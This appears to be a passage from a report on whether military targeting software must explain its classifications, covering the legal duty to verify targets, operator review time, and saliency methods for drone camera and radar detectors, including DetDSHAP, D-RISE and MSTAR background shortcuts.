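Neither the protocol nor the directive explicitly requires software to explain each classification, so the dispute is about whether the duty to verify implies such a requirement. Those who think it does start from Article 57, which puts the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. On this view, a commander needs grounds for believing that the particular truck being targeted is military. A label alone doesn't show whether the software relied on the truck or on the dirt road beneath it, so the commander can't tell whether this is one of the cases the software gets wrong. A commander who acts on the label alone is therefore assuming that this case is like the average one.

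They also argue from accountability. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* reported that Bonnie Docherty, a law lecturer at Harvard, planned to tell an Irish parliamentary committee that it would be difficult to hold operators or companies responsible for "the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand." She was discussing autonomous weapons. The argument is weaker when an operator approves each target, because a person made the decision, though that person may understand the software no better.

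The opposing view is that the law requires verification but leaves the method open. Few soldiers could explain the physics of a thermal sight or a laser rangefinder, but they reasonably rely on both because other people have tested them. If testers have measured a classifier's error rate in realistic conditions, a commander who knows that rate has good grounds for relying on the classifier, even if nobody can explain a particular label. Some military lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis that a machine might one day carry out as well as a person. The White House memorandum fits this view better than the first, because it calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable but does not list "explainable".

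The best reply to the comparison with sensors is that a classifier's errors are harder to predict. A rangefinder measures one physical quantity and fails in conditions its makers know about, such as fog, while a classifier's errors depend on details of the scene that testers may not have considered. False alarms can multiply in unfamiliar places, so test results from one valley may not predict performance well in the next. An explanation might warn the operator that the software is relying on something odd in the new valley.

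Defenders of testing can answer that the army should test the detector in the next valley too. They can add that software also produces the explanations, and that an unfaithful explanation can make a wrong label more convincing. A commander who trusts such an explanation is worse off than one who had only the label and a known error rate. The law also does not demand reasons from every human source, and an experienced analyst may recognise a tank at a glance but struggle to say how.

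The second view is closer to the treaty's text, but it depends on test results that match the place, the season and the mix of vehicles, which operators in the field often won't have. The word "everything" in "everything feasible" also limits this view. If an explanation takes two seconds to read and experiments show that it helps operators catch mistakes, an army would find it hard to justify leaving it out. The duty to verify gives no reason to include an explanation that experiments show doesn't help. The legal answer therefore depends partly on how people respond to explanations, which a later section covers.

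A rough calculation shows how much an explanation could help. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the detector flagged 59, of which 9.5 were military. Suppose an explanation shows that the software relied mainly on the background in half of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones, and the operator rejects all of those. About 33 flags remain, of which 8.6 are military, so the military share rises from 16% to 26%. Three-quarters of the remaining flags are still wrong, and the operator has rejected about one military vehicle. An independent check with the same error rates as the detector raised the share to 78% without any explanation. Using both would raise it to about 87%, if the second check's errors were also independent of the explanation.

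### Five questions for the operator

The rules imply questions that someone has to answer before an attack. The operator may not answer all of them, since a lawyer or an intelligence analyst may have better evidence.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Can an explanation of the classifier answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is an object there? | Raw imagery at full resolution, several frames, a second sensor such as infrared | Partly. It may show that a shadow or a rock produced the score. |
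| Is the class right? | Raw imagery, a second angle, a second sensor, the runner-up class | Partly. It may reveal a bad reason for the class, but a good reason doesn't prove the class right. |
| Is it a lawful target now? | Track history, reports on its use and load, current records of protected sites | No |
| Who else is nearby? | A wide view of the area, infrared, track history of people entering and leaving | No |
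| Has anything changed since the last look? | A new image beside an older one, live video, the date of each record | No |

Raw imagery means the picture without the box and label. An operator who sees the label first may look for features that fit it, so it would be better to show the picture alone briefly first, if time allows. A second angle helps because it changes the background and reveals sides of the object that the first view hid. The drone may have to fly around the object to get one, which could take a minute and alert the people below.

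Track history is a record of where an object has been. If a truck left a known ammunition depot an hour ago, that is evidence about its load that an image of its roof can't provide. The history can still mislead, as Ahmadi's errands in Kabul did, so the operator needs to know which parts were observed and which were inferred.

An explanation does little to answer the fourth question because it covers only the boxes that the software drew. If the software missed a child beside the truck, it drew no box for the child, so there is nothing to explain. The fifth question applies to the answers to the other four, all of which can go out of date. For example, a truck may have driven off and an identical one taken its place while the radio link was down.

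The Minab school strike shows the danger of relying on an outdated target record. In early 2026, during the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the people who maintained the target lists. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school, but analysts missed this information or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can ask for software to compare new images with old ones. It's unclear whether anyone did so here. Three senators have since cited reports that an AI targeting platform relied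 on outdated geographical data, though Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish this. Both accounts could be true if the platform drew on records that people had failed to update. Either way, explaining a drone's classifications would not have exposed the error, because the compound was already on a target list with an outdated entry. Article 52 names schools among the buildings that must be presumed civilian when their use is in doubt, but the outdated entry gave reviewers little reason to doubt that the target was military.

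### Time and authority to refuse

If answering all five questions takes four minutes, one operator can check 15 targets an hour. If the software sends 60 an hour, the operator can either spend one minute on each or check 15 properly and leave 45 unchecked. Software that sends targets faster widens this gap unless it also speeds up the checking, for example by placing the old and new images side by side. Albergotti writes that Palantir's Maven Smart System condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, and sees a risk that reviewers under pressure will approve targets without time to vet them.

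The operator also needs the authority to refuse an attack because of doubt alone. A rule that lets operators refuse only if they can show that a target is civilian would reverse the presumption in Articles 50 and 52. The system's default when time runs out matters just as much. If the system attacks unless someone objects, an operator who is still unsure at the deadline has in effect approved the attack.

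Members of Congress heard evidence on this problem in Washington on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps make. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the list leaned towards critics.

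The commission's record includes a widely discussed figure that the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He was writing about Lavender, an Israeli system that used data about people in Gaza, rather than drone images, to mark suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed his account and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. In 20 seconds an operator could compare a picture with its label, but would have little chance of finding out who else was in the building.

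## Showing which pixels drove a camera detection

An operator with 20 seconds to check a detection can glance at a saliency map to see whether the bright areas lie on the vehicle or on the ground beside it. This only works if the bright areas show which pixels actually drove the detection, and maps that do this are hard to make for a detector.

*DetDSHAP* (2025) presents a method for showing which pixels drove a detection. Hogan and Aouf, engineers at City, University of London, built it for YOLOv5, a widely used detector, and tested it partly on drone images.

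### Many boxes, each with a position

An image classifier gives one list of class scores for the whole picture, so an explanation has to account for a single number, such as the score for "tank". A detector also locates each object. For every candidate box, YOLOv5 produces four numbers for position and size, a score for each class, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. An image 640 pixels square yields 25,200 candidates. The software discards nearly all of them, including duplicate boxes around the same vehicle, before displaying the results.

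An explanation method built for classifiers cannot single out one of the boxes a detector draws. Applied to the "truck" score of a picture with six trucks, it may highlight all six, which doesn't help an operator who has to decide about one of them. Class and position can also depend on different pixels. A detector may classify a vehicle as a tank because of its gun barrel, but use the edge of its shadow to place the end of the box.

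### Dividing a score with Shapley values

DetDSHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an image, the players are regions or single pixels, and the payoff is the detector's score. Start with every region covered and uncover them one at a time. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears. That credit can depend on what was already visible, so a region's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

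φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set *S* of regions that leaves out region *i*. The number of regions in *S* is |S|, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* appear before *i*.

Suppose a detector boxes a vehicle as a tank with a score of 0.9. Divide the picture into the gun barrel (A), the hull (B) and the background (C), and suppose that covering different regions gives these scores for "tank":

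| Visible regions | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Three regions can appear in six orders:

| Order | Barrel (A) adds | Hull (B) adds | Background (C) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
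| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The three averages add up to the full score of 0.9. Covering one region at a time would lower the score by 0.3 for the barrel, 0.4 for the hull and 0.3 for the background, which adds up to 1.0. This total is too high because the barrel and hull together add 0.1 more to the score than they do separately, and covering each in turn counts that 0.1 twice.

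A third of the score comes from the background, which should worry the operator. A hull on this ground with no visible barrel scores 0.6, the same as a complete tank with the ground covered. A bulldozer whose body looks like a tank hull might therefore score as high here as a real tank would in unfamiliar terrain. The operator still has to check what the background contains, because fresh track marks leading up to the vehicle would be decent evidence of a tank, while bare dirt would be very weak evidence.

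The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of regions grows. Three regions need eight scores, but 20 need more than a million, which would take a detector that processes 35 images a second over eight hours. Methods that work on single pixels therefore have to approximate.

### Tracing one box back to its pixels

DetDSHAP first runs the detector on the image as usual. During this run, it records the input and output of each activation function, the simple formula that a unit applies to its input before passing the result on.

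The user then chooses a target box. The method compares it with every candidate using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have 0. Candidates with an IoU below 0.7 get no credit, which removes vehicles elsewhere in the picture from the explanation. If the detector has several classes, the method also sets the objectness score and the score of the chosen class to 1, so the credit it traces back belongs to that class.

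Finally, the method works backwards from the output to the pixels, dividing the credit at each layer. It uses the rules of DeepSHAP, an existing approximation of Shapley values. These rules compare the network's activity on this image with its activity on reference images. If a unit's input differs from the reference by Δx and its output by Δy, the credit passing back through it is multiplied by Δy/Δx. DeepSHAP averages the results over several reference images so that they depend less on any single one.

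Hogan and Aouf found that this ratio became extremely large on YOLO networks when Δx was close to zero, which made the maps useless. For differences smaller than one millionth, they replaced the ratio with the slope of the activation curve, σ(x)[1 + x(1 − σ(x))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They also added a rule for box positions, which YOLOv5 gives as offsets from a preset box. These offsets can be negative, so the rule credits units that push them in the negative direction for helping to place the box.

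The finished map colors pixels red if they raised the output and blue if they lowered it. In a street scene from VisDrone, a public set of drone images, the map for "motorcycle" concentrates on the machine, while the map for "person" focuses more on the rider's silhouette. The method also worked on the newer YOLOv11.

A user can also draw a target box around a vehicle the detector missed and see which pixels counted against detecting it. This partly fills a gap in ordinary explanations, which cover only the boxes the detector reported. But someone has to notice the missed vehicle first, and the method can't show which pixels mattered if none of the detector's candidate boxes overlaps the drawn box closely enough.

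### How well the maps matched objects

To test the maps, Hogan and Aouf invented a measure they call the wrapping game. It draws an outline around the pixels with the most credit and compares it with a hand-drawn outline of the object, again using IoU. They ran it on their own images from a self-driving car, with vehicles as the only class, and did not repeat it on drone images. They compared DetDSHAP with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that also passes credit backwards through the network. LRP reached the higher peak score, but DetDSHAP did better on objects that the detector had boxed with low confidence, where an operator probably needs help most.

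A map can score well in this game without being faithful. In the tank example, a faithful map would spread a third of the credit over the background, so its outline might fit the tank badly. A false map that left out the background would fit much better and score higher.

A second test came from shrinking the network to suit a drone's small computer. The backward pass gives credit to filters, the pattern-matching units inside the network, as well as to pixels. Hogan and Aouf added up each filter's contributions over a batch of images, ignoring plus and minus signs. They deleted the filters with the lowest totals, retrained the network briefly, and repeated the process. The table gives accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes. Here it is averaged over IoU requirements from 50% to 95%.

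| Training images | Parameters before and after | mAP before and after | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, one class | 7.0 million, 1.3 million | 70.7, 68.8 | 1.62, 1.22 |
| VisDrone, ten classes | 46.3 million, 23.9 million | 23.1, 22.1 | 6.40, 5.67 |
| COCO, 80 classes of everyday objects | 21.2 million, 6.5 million | 44.1, 39.1 | 5.38, 4.38 |

On the car images, the researchers could remove 80% of the parameters before accuracy fell noticeably. When they ranked filters by LRP instead, accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of filters and never recovered to more than half its original level. They argue that a method can only prune this well if it assigns credit to the real causes of the output. This is decent evidence that the filter totals are meaningful, but weaker evidence about a single map, because the totals average over many images and the retraining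 can compensate for a bad deletion.

The shrunken VisDrone detector also missed a larger share of objects, so an operator would see fewer boxes. A map computed on the full network might not accurately show which pixels drove the detections of the smaller network that runs on the drone.

### Grad-CAM and D-RISE

Grad-CAM is a faster and older method. Late in a network, each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where it responded to the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell, meaning how much the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids:

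wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

*Y* is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of filter *k* in cell (i, j), and *Z* is the number of cells. The first sum runs over the cells and the second over the filters. Taking the maximum with zero removes all evidence against the class.

In the version of Grad-CAM that Hogan and Aouf tried, each cell of the map is 32 pixels across. A vehicle 20 pixels across fills less than half the area of one cell, so the map can't separate the vehicle from the ground around it, which is the distinction the operator wants. On one of their car pictures, Grad-CAM produced a broad blob over the bonnet and windscreen, while DetDSHAP traced the grille and headlights. The comparison was a little unfair, because they averaged Grad-CAM's maps for three cars but used DetDSHAP to explain only one.

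D-RISE treats the detector as a sealed box. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector again and checks whether the target box survives. If *t* is the target box, the weight of each random mask Mᵢ is the best match among the new boxes *d*:

wᵢ = max over *d* of [ IoU(t, d) × class similarity(t, d) × objectness(d) ]

The heat at pixel *x* is the average of wᵢ × Mᵢ(x) over all the masks, where Mᵢ(x) is 1 if the pixel stays visible and 0 if the mask covers it. Pixels that were usually visible when the detector still found the box appear bright.

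If the scores in the tank example are used as the weights and the masks cover each combination of regions equally often, the average weight is 0.60 when the hull is visible, 0.575 when the background is visible, and 0.55 when the barrel is visible. These averages rank the regions in the same order as the Shapley values, but they are close together and don't add up to the score. An operator could see which region mattered most but could not tell that a third of the score came from the background.

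The need for so many runs is a bigger drawback. In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a student project with the German Aerospace Center, Ben Hassine (2025) says D-RISE and similar methods need 1,000 to 5,000 runs of the detector for each explanation. At 35 runs a second, that takes about 29 to 143 seconds. The onboard computer in *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* processed five frames a second, so it would need about 3 to 17 minutes, if it did nothing else.

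| | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | DetDSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the detector | Internal responses and gradients | Only its input and its boxes | Every layer |
| Cost per explanation | One forward and one backward pass | 1,000 to 5,000 forward passes | Forward and backward passes, with several reference images |
| Finest detail | One grid cell, often many pixels wide | Depends on the size of the random patches | Single pixels |
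| Small objects from the air | Often loses them among their surroundings | Usable with small patches, which usually need more runs | Sharp in the published examples, but without a test of accuracy |

D-RISE still has a practical advantage, because an army could run it on a detector whose manufacturer refuses to reveal the network.

Ben Hassine tried to combine the speed of Grad-CAM with the accuracy of D-RISE. The project used 748 aerial images with 215,986 marked vehicles. Each pixel covered between 5 and 45 centimetres of ground, so a 4.5-metre car could be as short as 10 pixels. The new method starts from the grid cell that produced the box and uses gradients to find which pixels could influence that cell, instead of stretching a coarse grid over the picture. It scored between 0.589 and 0.868 on tests of faithfulness, matching or beating the slow methods, and ran at least ten times faster.

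The maps showed that the detector relied mainly on vehicles' roofs, shadows and surroundings. Shadows and white shapes resembling trucks also caused false alarms. In some pictures, nearby buildings lowered the scores of real cars so much that the detector missed them.

### Deleting pixels and scrambling the network

The usual test of a map's faithfulness deletes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered, the detection score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly.

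In the tank example, a faithful map ranks the hull first, then the background, then the barrel. Deleting them in that order takes the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A map that looks more sensible might rank the barrel first, then the hull, then the background. Deleting them in that order would lower the score more slowly, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which shows that this map is less faithful.

A different test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognize a tank, so its map should change completely. If the map still outlines the tank, the method was probably just tracing edges in the picture.

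Researchers who work with aerial and satellite images seldom run such tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a review of about 200 publications, only 16 of which measured the quality of their explanations numerically. Hogan and Aouf didn't run a deletion or scrambling test on their maps either, so the evidence for DetDSHAP comes from the wrapping game and the pruning.

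The tests can also go wrong because deleting a pixel means painting it another colour, often black, and a picture with a black rectangle in it is unlike any the network was trained on. When Klotz and colleagues painted a black patch over part of a field, the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Methods that cover parts of the image to make a map, including D-RISE, can have the same problem.

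They also tested ten quality measures by applying them to five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, on three sets of satellite images, one from Europe and two from Asia. They then disturbed the images and the networks. A good measure should stay steady when the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class and react when it does change the class. A perfect measure would score 1 for reliability.

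- Measures of whether the map stays stable under slight noise scored highest, at 0.79 and 0.68.
- Measures based on scrambling the network, or on comparing the maps for two different classes, scored 0.68 and 0.60.
- Two measures based on deletion scored 0.60 and 0.56.
- Measures of whether the map matches a hand-drawn outline came last, at 0.52 and 0.51.

The wrapping game belongs to the group that came last, which somewhat weakens the evidence for DetDSHAP. The comparison is indirect because Klotz and colleagues studied networks that classify land cover, where a forest may fill the whole picture. When it does, any map matches the outline perfectly, and deleting half the trees still leaves plenty of forest. A truck that covers 100 pixels avoids both problems, so outlines and deletion may both work better for vehicles.

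Deletion became more reliable when the researchers removed the least important areas first and filled the gaps with an average value. On the European images, these changes raised reliability to 0.75, from 0.61 when they removed the most important areas first and filled the gaps with black.

Of the five explanation methods, the paper recommends Grad-CAM as a general starting point. It did well on most measures and took 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre processor, whereas LIME, a method that repeatedly covers parts of the image, took 28.6 seconds. That advice may not carry over to drones, because Grad-CAM highlights only a coarse area. This is good enough for a forest, but it can't show whether the detector used a small truck or the road beneath it.

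Klotz and colleagues also warn that a reliable measure isn't necessarily a valid one. Maps of random noise scored best on one of the stability measures in two of the three image sets, so an operator can't infer much from a map's consistency across frames.

### "Why a tank?" and "why a tank and not a truck?"

An operator often needs to know what separated the reported class from the runner-up. One who already knows that the object is a vehicle may not care which pixels suggested a vehicle. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) sorts explanations by whether they justify one class alone or compare it with another, and by whether they concern a narrow class such as "sports car" or a broad group such as "car". Most saliency maps show only what supported one class, and users can easily mistake that for what separated it from another.

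The tank example shows the difference. Suppose the same box also has a truck score of 0.40, and that the barrel counts against "truck". Shapley values allow simple subtraction, so each region's share of the difference between the classes is its tank share minus its truck share:

| Region | Share of tank score | Share of truck score | Tank minus truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
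| Hull | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Background | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The hull contributes most to the "tank" score but slightly favours "truck" when the two scores are compared. The barrel accounts for the largest share of the gap between the scores, and the background accounts for 40%. An operator who saw only the ordinary map would see the hull highlighted most brightly and might feel reassured by evidence that fits a truck at least as well.

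The operator should check the apparent barrel in the raw image. If it is a pole lying across a truck bed, the "tank" label loses most of its support. To compare classes, the system must also keep the runner-up class, which many displays discard.

Elisha and colleagues propose a deletion test for comparisons. It blacks out the pixels that favour the reported class over its rival, from the top 10% up to 90%, and measures how far the scores shift towards the rival. For a tank and a truck, this is the area under the curve of

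f_truck(x_α) − f_tank(x_α),

where x_α is the image with the top fraction α of pixels blacked out and *f* is the score for each class. A larger area means the map found pixels that really separate the two.

They tested ten methods on everyday photographs. With one common network and a standard set of photographs, Grad-CAM adapted for comparisons scored 22.6, while an adapted version of SHAP, the family of Shapley approximations that includes DetDSHAP, scored 15.9. The best score, 25.1, went to a method that several of the same researchers had developed earlier. SHAP also came last of five methods on the ordinary deletion test. The tests used image classifiers, and DetDSHAP has its own rules for detectors, so it may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an approximation is faithful just because the arithmetic of exact Shapley values is neat.

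### Explanations on demand

Explaining every box in every frame would overwhelm both the computer and the operator. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, propose running the detector continuously and computing explanations only when something triggers them. Their system, Digital Shield, pairs the detector YOLOv8l with SHAP. It explains a detection in any of three situations:

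- The class is on a list of high-priority ones, such as tanks, artillery and military aircraft.
- The score is uncertain, for example between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The operator asks.

The researchers, at Prince Sultan University in Riyadh, used a public collection of 26,315 images in 12 classes, including soldiers, civilians and civilian vehicles. Their detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 92.3, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the real object, measured as IoU, was at least 50%. An older YOLO model reached 88.7. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because they searched for the best training settings for their own model and left the other models on their defaults. They describe the test set as 15% of the images, but the 1,396 they list are about 5%.

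Digital Shield processes 35 frames a second on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a large graphics card in a ground station. That speed covers only detection. Al-Omari and colleagues do not report how long an explanation takes, so the operator's wait could be one second or one minute. They expect to compress the model for use on a drone and acknowledge that this could change the explanations.

The triggers would prompt an explanation for the tank with a score of 0.9, because tanks are on the list. They would probably not prompt one for the farm truck on a dirt road that a detector labels a military truck with a score of 0.9. Military trucks are not among the researchers' examples of high-priority classes, and the score is well outside the uncertain range. The operator would have to request an explanation, and an operator who trusts the label has little reason to. Adding military trucks to the list would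 fix this case but produce many more explanations. A tank that stays in view for 10 seconds already appears in 350 frames, so the system would also need a tracker to avoid explaining the same vehicle hundreds of times.

Al-Omari and colleagues didn't test the system with operators or measure how faithful its explanations are. They expect analysts to reduce false alarms by confirming detections that depend on a chassis or turret and dismissing those that depend on shadows. But the detector in Ben Hassine's project also used shadows to find real vehicles, so an analyst who dismissed every detection that relied on them would miss some real targets. Al-Omari's team leaves it to future trials to measure whether the explanations make decisions more accurate, how much time they take, and whether operators become confident only when they are right. Experiments on other saliency maps, covered in a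 later section, give some idea of what those trials might find.

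## Explaining targets found by radar and infrared

A saliency map on a camera image is useful partly because the operator can look at the highlighted area and see, for example, that the software took a pole for a gun barrel. Aircraft and drones also carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, but an untrained operator can check much less in a radar image.

### How radar builds an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses as the aircraft flies past an area and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. A pulse travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 20 microseconds has made a 6 km round trip to something 3 km away.

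Delay alone can't separate two objects at the same distance. A narrow beam could, but it would need a long antenna. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a 30 cm antenna produces a beam about 500 metres wide at a range of 5 km. SAR solves this with the aircraft's own movement. The distance to each point on the ground changes slightly from pulse to pulse, which shifts the phase of the echo (the part of its cycle in which the wave arrives). A computer stores the echoes and, for each point, adds them up after correcting for the shifts that point would cause, as if one antenna stretched along the whole flight path. The finest detail along the path is roughly

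λR / 2L,

where λ is the wavelength, *R* the distance and *L* the length of the path. A 250-metre path gives a resolution of 30 cm in this example.

The radar image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness shows how much of the pulse came back. Two metal plates that meet at a right angle can return the pulse strongly and show up as a bright dot, while a smooth sloping plate deflects it and may look black. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) describes radar targets as sets of separate bright points, without the continuous outlines of a photograph. The pattern also depends heavily on the viewing geometry, as *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) notes, so the same tank can look different after turning a few degrees.

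The vehicle also blocks the pulses and leaves a dark shadow on its far side. The shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is the angle of the radar beam below horizontal. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow 9.3 metres long at 15° and 2.5 metres long at 45°.

*Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images* (Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi, 2020) states that analysts need years of training to use such radar images, though it cites no test of untrained readers. An operator without that training can't check the label "T-72 tank" against a cluster of dots. A heat map might help by showing that the software relied on the cluster and not the field around it, but the operator still can't tell whether the cluster is a tank.

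### Heat maps made for radar

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images*, trained a network on satellite radar images of aircraft and three kinds of ship, then compared heat maps on 14 images. Grad-CAM and other methods designed for photographs produced bright areas that spread well beyond the targets, and Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background. Their own method, which multiplies the network's weighted internal responses by the radar image, produced bright areas that covered the targets almost completely.

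Multiplying importance by brightness makes the maps tidier but may make them less faithful. Suppose a vehicle's pixels have an importance of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.9, while the ground's pixels have an importance of 0.6 and a brightness of 0.1. The products are 0.27 and 0.06, so the map shows the vehicle as more than four times as important as the ground, although the network relied more on the ground. The multiplication would also hide any use of the shadow, because shadows are dark. Sun and colleagues judged the maps by eye and ran no deletion test. They think Grad-CAM highlighted the background because of the unusual way radar forms images, but the network may have used the background.

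*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) instead builds the explanation into the classifier. According to the paper, earlier designs gave the network inputs that people could interpret but left the deeper features unexplained. Even a transparent classifier would need to connect its deeper features to something an operator recognises, such as a turret.

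### A radar image as a graph

*PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a radar classifier built for commanders who need more than a label. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, used a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points.

Each pixel becomes a point, or vertex, whose starting value is the pixel's brightness. The software links each vertex to its eight neighbours, so an image 128 pixels square becomes a graph with 16,384 vertices and 64,770 links. In each layer, the network averages a vertex's values with its neighbours' and combines the result with the vertex's own values, using weights learned in training. A pixel with brightness 0.9 among eight pixels at 0.1 has an average of about 0.19, so keeping its own value separate preserves the bright dot. The network then reduces each small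 block of vertices to its maximum values. After several layers, a final stage converts the remaining values into a probability for each class.

To explain a result, the software finds the vertices that contributed most in each layer, traces them back to the original image and colours the corresponding pixels red. The operator still has to work out which parts of the vehicle the red pixels show. The graph doesn't help, because every image has the same grid of links.

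The screen also lists the most probable classes. The paper gives three examples:

| Actual vehicle | Most probable classes |
|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 2S1 52.6%, ZSU-23-4 33.5%, T-62 6.3%, BTR-70 4.5% |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | BMP-2 46.4%, BTR-70 39.2%, BTR-60 6.8%, T-72 4.2% |
| T-72 tank | BRDM-2 26.6%, T-72 25.4%, BTR-70 17.0%, BTR-60 14.6% |

The correct class came second in both errors, and the T-72 was only about one point behind the BRDM-2, a scout car. But three examples are too few to establish how large a lead is safe, and the paper doesn't test whether the probabilities are calibrated. The probabilities also cover only the ten classes in the dataset.

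Wijeratne and colleagues reported 99.2% accuracy on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. That was a strong result in 2024 but not clearly a record, because the paper lists an earlier network at 99.30% in one table and 92.35% in another.

In the paper's examples, the red pixels fall on the vehicle and its shadow when the label is right and scatter over the background when it is wrong. The researchers advise commanders to consider the influence of the background when the software misclassifies a vehicle, but a commander doesn't know which labels are wrong. Red pixels on the background would be more useful as a sign of error, though the researchers didn't measure how often that sign would be right, and other research on MSTAR suggests that it would often be a false alarm.

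### Recognising the ground around the vehicle

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released the MSTAR radar images in the late 1990s. In the standard test, engineers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and the ground around each type of vehicle looks much the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore learn to classify a vehicle from the ground around it.

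Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, removing the vehicle and leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. He then trained and tested a modern network on these frames, repeating the process three times. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

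He ran similar tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types recorded in several kinds of terrain. For the last column of this table, the network trained on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognise vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
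| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes the network did better without the wider background, so the background had been causing errors. Without it, accuracy was still only 30.8%, so something else also failed to transfer. Part of the reason may be that the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, which left more than two-thirds of the square as ground. A network already trained on about 180,000 other radar images scored 79.2% on the MSTAR backgrounds but only 16.8% on whole images from new scenes.

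Shaya's results show that the background is enough to identify many vehicles, but because he trained separate networks on the blanked images, they don't show how much a network uses the background when the vehicle is visible. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this with Shapley values. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and surrounding ground, then calculated each region's contribution to the score for the correct class. Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%. In one network, the vehicle region lowered the score for the correct class for some classes.

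The networks relied on the ground partly because the ratio between a vehicle's brightness and the ground's was typical of the vehicle's class, in both the training and the test images. Li and colleagues randomly changed the ground's brightness to break this link. The ground then contributed a smaller share to the classifications, but the larger networks still used its texture.

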